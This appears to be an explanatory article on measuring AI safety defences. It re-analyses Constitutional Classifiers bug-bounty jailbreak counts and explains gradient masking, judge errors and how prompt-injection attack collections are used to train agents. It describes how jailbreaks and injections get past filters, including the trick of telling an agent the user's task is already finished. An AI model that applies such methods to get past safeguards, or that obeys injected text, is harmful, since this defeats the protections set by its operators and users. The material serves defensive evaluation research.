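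At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filters would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. Suppose one of those 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and the filters stop half of such attempts. They would then refuse 10,000 requests for each attempt they stop. Even if every refusal is a mistake, the filters are worth having if stopping one attempt matters more than avoiding 10,000 refusals. Most people would accept that for weapons capable of mass killing. At the prototype's 44% refusal rate, there would be 8.8 million refusals for each attempt stopped.

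### Thirteen breaks and two

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a serious break when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight. They divided the number of breaks by the number of queries because some designs faced many more attempts than others.

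The ranges below are exact 95% intervals calculated from those counts, assuming that breaks are independent random events. For 13 breaks, the lower end is the rate at which testers would find 13 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would find 13 or fewer equally rarely.

| Design | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
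| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, which matches the fall from 18.7 to 8.8. But the interval for the exchange classifier contains the whole interval for the older filters. The exchange classifier received only a quarter of the queries, so even if the two designs were equally easy to break, there would be about a 25% chance of it having two or fewer of the 15 breaks. The data are consistent with anything from a 95% reduction in the break rate to a doubling. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one reported would take roughly two million queries on each design.

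The final system's single break is no more conclusive. If the systems were equally robust, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives eight breaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result that good about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer family is more robust than the older filters, but it doesn't show which new design is best.

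The first two designs differ even less in universal jailbreaks, which are the main concern. Testers found four against the older filters (5.8 per million queries) and one against the exchange classifier (4.4 per million). They found none against the final system in 198,000 queries, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older filters' rate, that many queries would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time.

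These calculations understate the uncertainty because queries are not independent. A tester who finds one weakness may turn it into several breaks, and a single expert can matter more than thousands of routine attempts. The tests also used different models, with the older filters guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. For the last two designs, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and scoring checklists, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones.

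Testers may also have gained experience between campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants in an earlier programme moved to a new one on Opus 4 in May 2025. That experience could have helped them break the newer filters, or left them relying on methods that no longer worked.

### Breaks from outside the bounty programme

In 569,000 queries, the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the design with two exchange classifiers in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore measures only what its participants could do. The final system might also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed, since its result comes from the same kind of programme with about a third as many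 queries.

A month after the announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has used that name for several designs, so this result alone doesn't show that the attack broke the final one. But because the attack is automated, a count of human attempts is a poor guide to the effort an attacker needs.

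Even without the break counts, there is good reason to prefer the final system to the older filters. It adds about 3.5% as much computation as the older design and refuses slightly less traffic, and nothing in the tests suggests that it is easier to break. But this isn't evidence that it would stop a skilled attacker with automated tools.

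## How evaluations mislead and how to notice

A low attack success rate can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack isn't working properly. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they studied with well-known tools, and concluded that the original tests had failed because of poor method, not a lack of technology. Other errors make a defence look weaker than it is. A careful reader can find signs of most errors of both kinds.

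### Masked gradients

A defence masks the gradient if an attack that follows the gradient no longer finds inputs that produce a wrong answer, even though some permitted inputs still would. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. The defence may include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. It may add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may chain so many calculations together that the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing.

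Gradient masking can happen by accident. One of the thirteen defences took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, this returns the original score, but numerical errors made the gradients unreliable, and the defence failed once the step was removed.

Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs it keeps, so the model's scores change abruptly. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. They had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and had also used attacks transferred from other models. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

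When Tramèr and colleagues ran a gradient attack for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training alone had kept 47% accuracy on the same photo collection, under almost the same limit on changes to the image. The added defence had seemed to increase robustness, but it had apparently destroyed the robustness that adversarial training provides.

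Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The second attacker has more information and should do at least as well |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A working search should beat guessing |
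| Allowing larger changes brings no more successes | All the smaller changes are still available, along with many new ones |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on changes | The attacker could simply replace the input with one from another class |

The last two rows concern the size of the permitted changes. If doubling that size brings no more successes, the attack is probably faulty. An attack that gains no successes from twice as many steps, however, has probably finished searching, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking for this.

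A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case. Some developers also skip checks that would have worked. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in that image defence. One was to plot the loss around an input. The plot was full of spikes and became much smoother when the defence's randomness was switched off.

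Comparing attacks with and without gradients is less informative for language models, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable even against undefended models. A gradient-free attack may therefore do better for reasons unrelated to gradient masking. A more useful check is to run the same attack, with the same settings, on the system with its defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence of robustness. If it succeeds, the testers can switch the parts of the defence back on one at a time to see which part stops it.

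### Defences tuned to the test

A developer who repeatedly tests a defence against one attack, and keeps every change that lowers the attack's success rate, may end up with a defence that works only against that attack. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that relied on a side effect of standard attacks, which tend to produce images that the model mislabels either with unusually high confidence or by a narrow margin. The detector added random noise to each image and rejected it if the model's scores changed in an unusual way. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it.

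Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave the two images similar scores. The detector then caught 17% of attacks using one kind of noise and 10% using ten kinds. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The detector had learned to recognise marks left by particular attack programs, which a new program didn't have to leave.

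Readers should be suspicious of a defence when the only evidence for it is a near-zero success rate for a public set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that such defences were often among the easiest to break.

The check is to reserve at least one attack for the final test, and it has to differ in kind from the attacks used in development. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions two popular image attacks that are nearly identical apart from a random first step, so running both adds little. A filter developed against GCG's unreadable suffixes needs to be tested on fluent text, such as PAIR's prompts.

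If the developers revise the defence after seeing how it performs against an unfamiliar attack, that attack has become part of development, and the next version needs to be tested with a new one. An unfamiliar attack tests only whether the defence generalises, so the testers also need an attack designed to beat this particular defence.

### Judges that make mistakes

Even a judge that is right 98% of the time can make an iterative attack look successful when it isn't, because every attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent. After 200 failed attempts on a case, there is a 98% chance that it has recorded at least one success. The measured attack success rate could be 98% even if no attempt broke the defence.

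*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 automated test runs on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. With rewards added to guide the search, one setup recorded 18 successes, but the researchers could not verify any of them as a real attack.

Judges also miss successful attacks. Like any other model, a judge model has weaknesses, and a reply in disguised language may fool it. The problem is worst when the judge resembles the defence. If the same model filters replies and scores the test, any reply that gets past the filter will probably get past the judge too, and the reported success rate will be close to zero however many attacks work. Deep and colleagues had a version of this problem, because their filter and their scoring program both searched for exact copies of the secret text.

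People should therefore review a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, including some that the judge counted as failures. Suppose a judge labels 80 of 1,000 replies harmful. Reviewers read 40 of these and agree that 24, or 60%, are harmful, which suggests about 48 real successes among the 80. They also read 100 of the other 920 replies and find two harmful ones, which suggests about 18 more. The corrected total is about 66, or 6.6%.

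That figure is close to the judge's 8% only because two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It is also uncertain, because two harmful replies in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The judge may therefore have missed as few as two harmful replies or as many as 65.

A search that stops at its first false success may miss a real attack it would have found later, so testers should restart the search on those cases instead of just deleting the false successes.

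### Attacks that should not count

An attack on a classifier is invalid if the altered text no longer has the original label. If a word swap turns a favourable review into a lukewarm one, the classifier may be right to change its answer. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 600 of them. Accuracy under attack appears to be 30%. If people who haven't seen the originals label the 600 altered reviews and disagree with the original label on 15% of them, 90 of the attacks are invalid, and accuracy rises to 39%.

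Even 39% may be too high. The search stopped on those 90 reviews because it had recorded a success, and it might have found a valid change if it had continued. The best remedy is to tighten the rules on permitted changes and run the attack again. An evaluation may be misleading if the attack's success rate depends heavily on how loosely the testers define similar meaning.

A jailbroken model can also comply but give poor answers. This can happen when the attacker has to disguise the request and the reply, as in the attacks on Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured the damage with four-option science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing in the first case and only 15% in the second.

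Testers can repeat this check for any jailbreak by putting harmless questions with known answers through the same disguise. If accuracy drops sharply, a judge who counts every detailed and confident reply as a success will overstate the danger, because many of the details will be wrong. The jailbreak can still be dangerous, because the model may answer easier questions correctly even when the disguise ruins its answers to difficult ones. Cunningham and colleagues also expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. A report should give the drop in accuracy alongside the attack success rate, so that readers can judge how useful the answers would be.

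### Many copies of one attack

Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it, saving every injection that works and training the agent on the collection. A larger collection sounds better. However, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, report cases in which training on more attacks left the agent easier to hijack. (This is a separate paper from the earlier comparison of fixed and revised injections by He and colleagues.)

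RL-Hammer and PISmith are two published programs that use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. In a comparison against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, RL-Hammer broke 187 of 560 practice tasks and collected 4,282 working injections, while PISmith broke 385 and collected 7,132.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. One was fixed, and the other two revised their injections up to about 250 times per task. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method in which the agent imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also tested their own attack program, part of a system called PIPETTE. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

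| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

He and colleagues think that the two older programs kept finding the same attacks. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both programs encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that their program could meet this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

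To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 of 250 training steps. PIPETTE, which gives the attacking model an extra reward for successful injections that use a new strategy, reached about 0.60. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because a language model did the grading and PIPETTE's attacker had trained to do well on a closely related measure.

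The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is weaker. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks in three of the four comparisons. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections), so we can learn little about the effect of size from those rows.

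PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most robust agent in every row. The results therefore support the view that variety matters more than quantity, but they don't support the claim that extra attacks do harm.

A large number of attacks can make a test seem more varied than it was. A developer who reports that an agent withstood 5,000 attacks may have tried five tricks in a thousand wordings each. Readers should look for a description of how the attacks differ, and testers should group them by strategy and report the success rate for each group. Testers can also keep one whole group out of training to check whether the defence works against a strategy it wasn't trained on.

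When several attacks target the same cases, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting a case as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose three attacks each break 10 of 40 tasks. Together they break 10 tasks if they all succeed on the same ones, and 30 if there is no overlap. The highest single rate is 25% either way, so it can understate how many tasks are broken. The table has the same limitation, and the share of tasks that at least one attack could hijack may be higher than it shows.

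### Small samples and single runs

If an attack fails in all of 100 trials, its true success rate may still be as high as about 3%, by the same 3/n rule as for false positives. The rule comes from the chance that all 100 trials fail, which is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup> if each independently succeeds with probability p. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

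When an attack never succeeds in testing, the upper limit on its true success rate is higher if there were fewer trials. One of the iterative attacks failed in all 40 tasks against a Llama agent trained with the full PIPETTE system, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Counting rewordings of the same attack as separate trials also overstates the evidence. If the 100 trials were ten rewordings of each of ten attacks, and all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials and the upper limit rises to 26%. These intervals don't cover attacks that the testers didn't try, so a limit of 3% applies to one attack on one kind of case, not to the worst case.

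Luck also affects the search for attacks. Automated attacks make random choices, so the same program may find different attacks when run with a different random seed (the number that determines those choices). *Large Empirical Case Study* found that results varied eightfold between seeds, more than they varied with the algorithm's settings. A defence could therefore look much stronger after an unlucky search than after a lucky one. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an image attack from new starting points can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.

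Testers should run each attack search several times. To compare two defences, they should report the average and spread across runs. To estimate the worst case, they should count a case as broken if any run breaks it, and include every run in the attack budget.

Results for each case can settle comparisons that totals leave open. In the PIPETTE study, the two Qwen3-4B agents trained by reinforcement learning were compromised on 11 and 19 of the same 40 tasks. These totals don't show how many tasks were in both groups. If all 11 were among the 19, the agents differed on eight tasks, all in the first agent's favour, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If only five tasks were in both groups, the first agent did better on 14 tasks and worse on six, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

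Many researchers don't report uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey by Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

### What a report must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a long checklist and warns against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could probably satisfy every item. A report can still give readers what they need to look for errors themselves. At a minimum, it should state:

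- what the attacker wants, knows, can see and may change
- the exact system tested, including model versions, prompts, filters and thresholds, with code if possible
- each attack and its settings, how the testers adapted it to the defence, and whether the developers had used it while building the defence
- the attack budget and its unit, the number of separate runs, and the success rate at several budgets
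- the success rate of the same attacks with the defence switched off
- benign accuracy with and without the defence, at the same settings as in the attack test
- who or what judged success, by what definition, and how often human reviewers disagreed
- the number of cases and of distinct attack strategies, with uncertainty ranges and the result for each case
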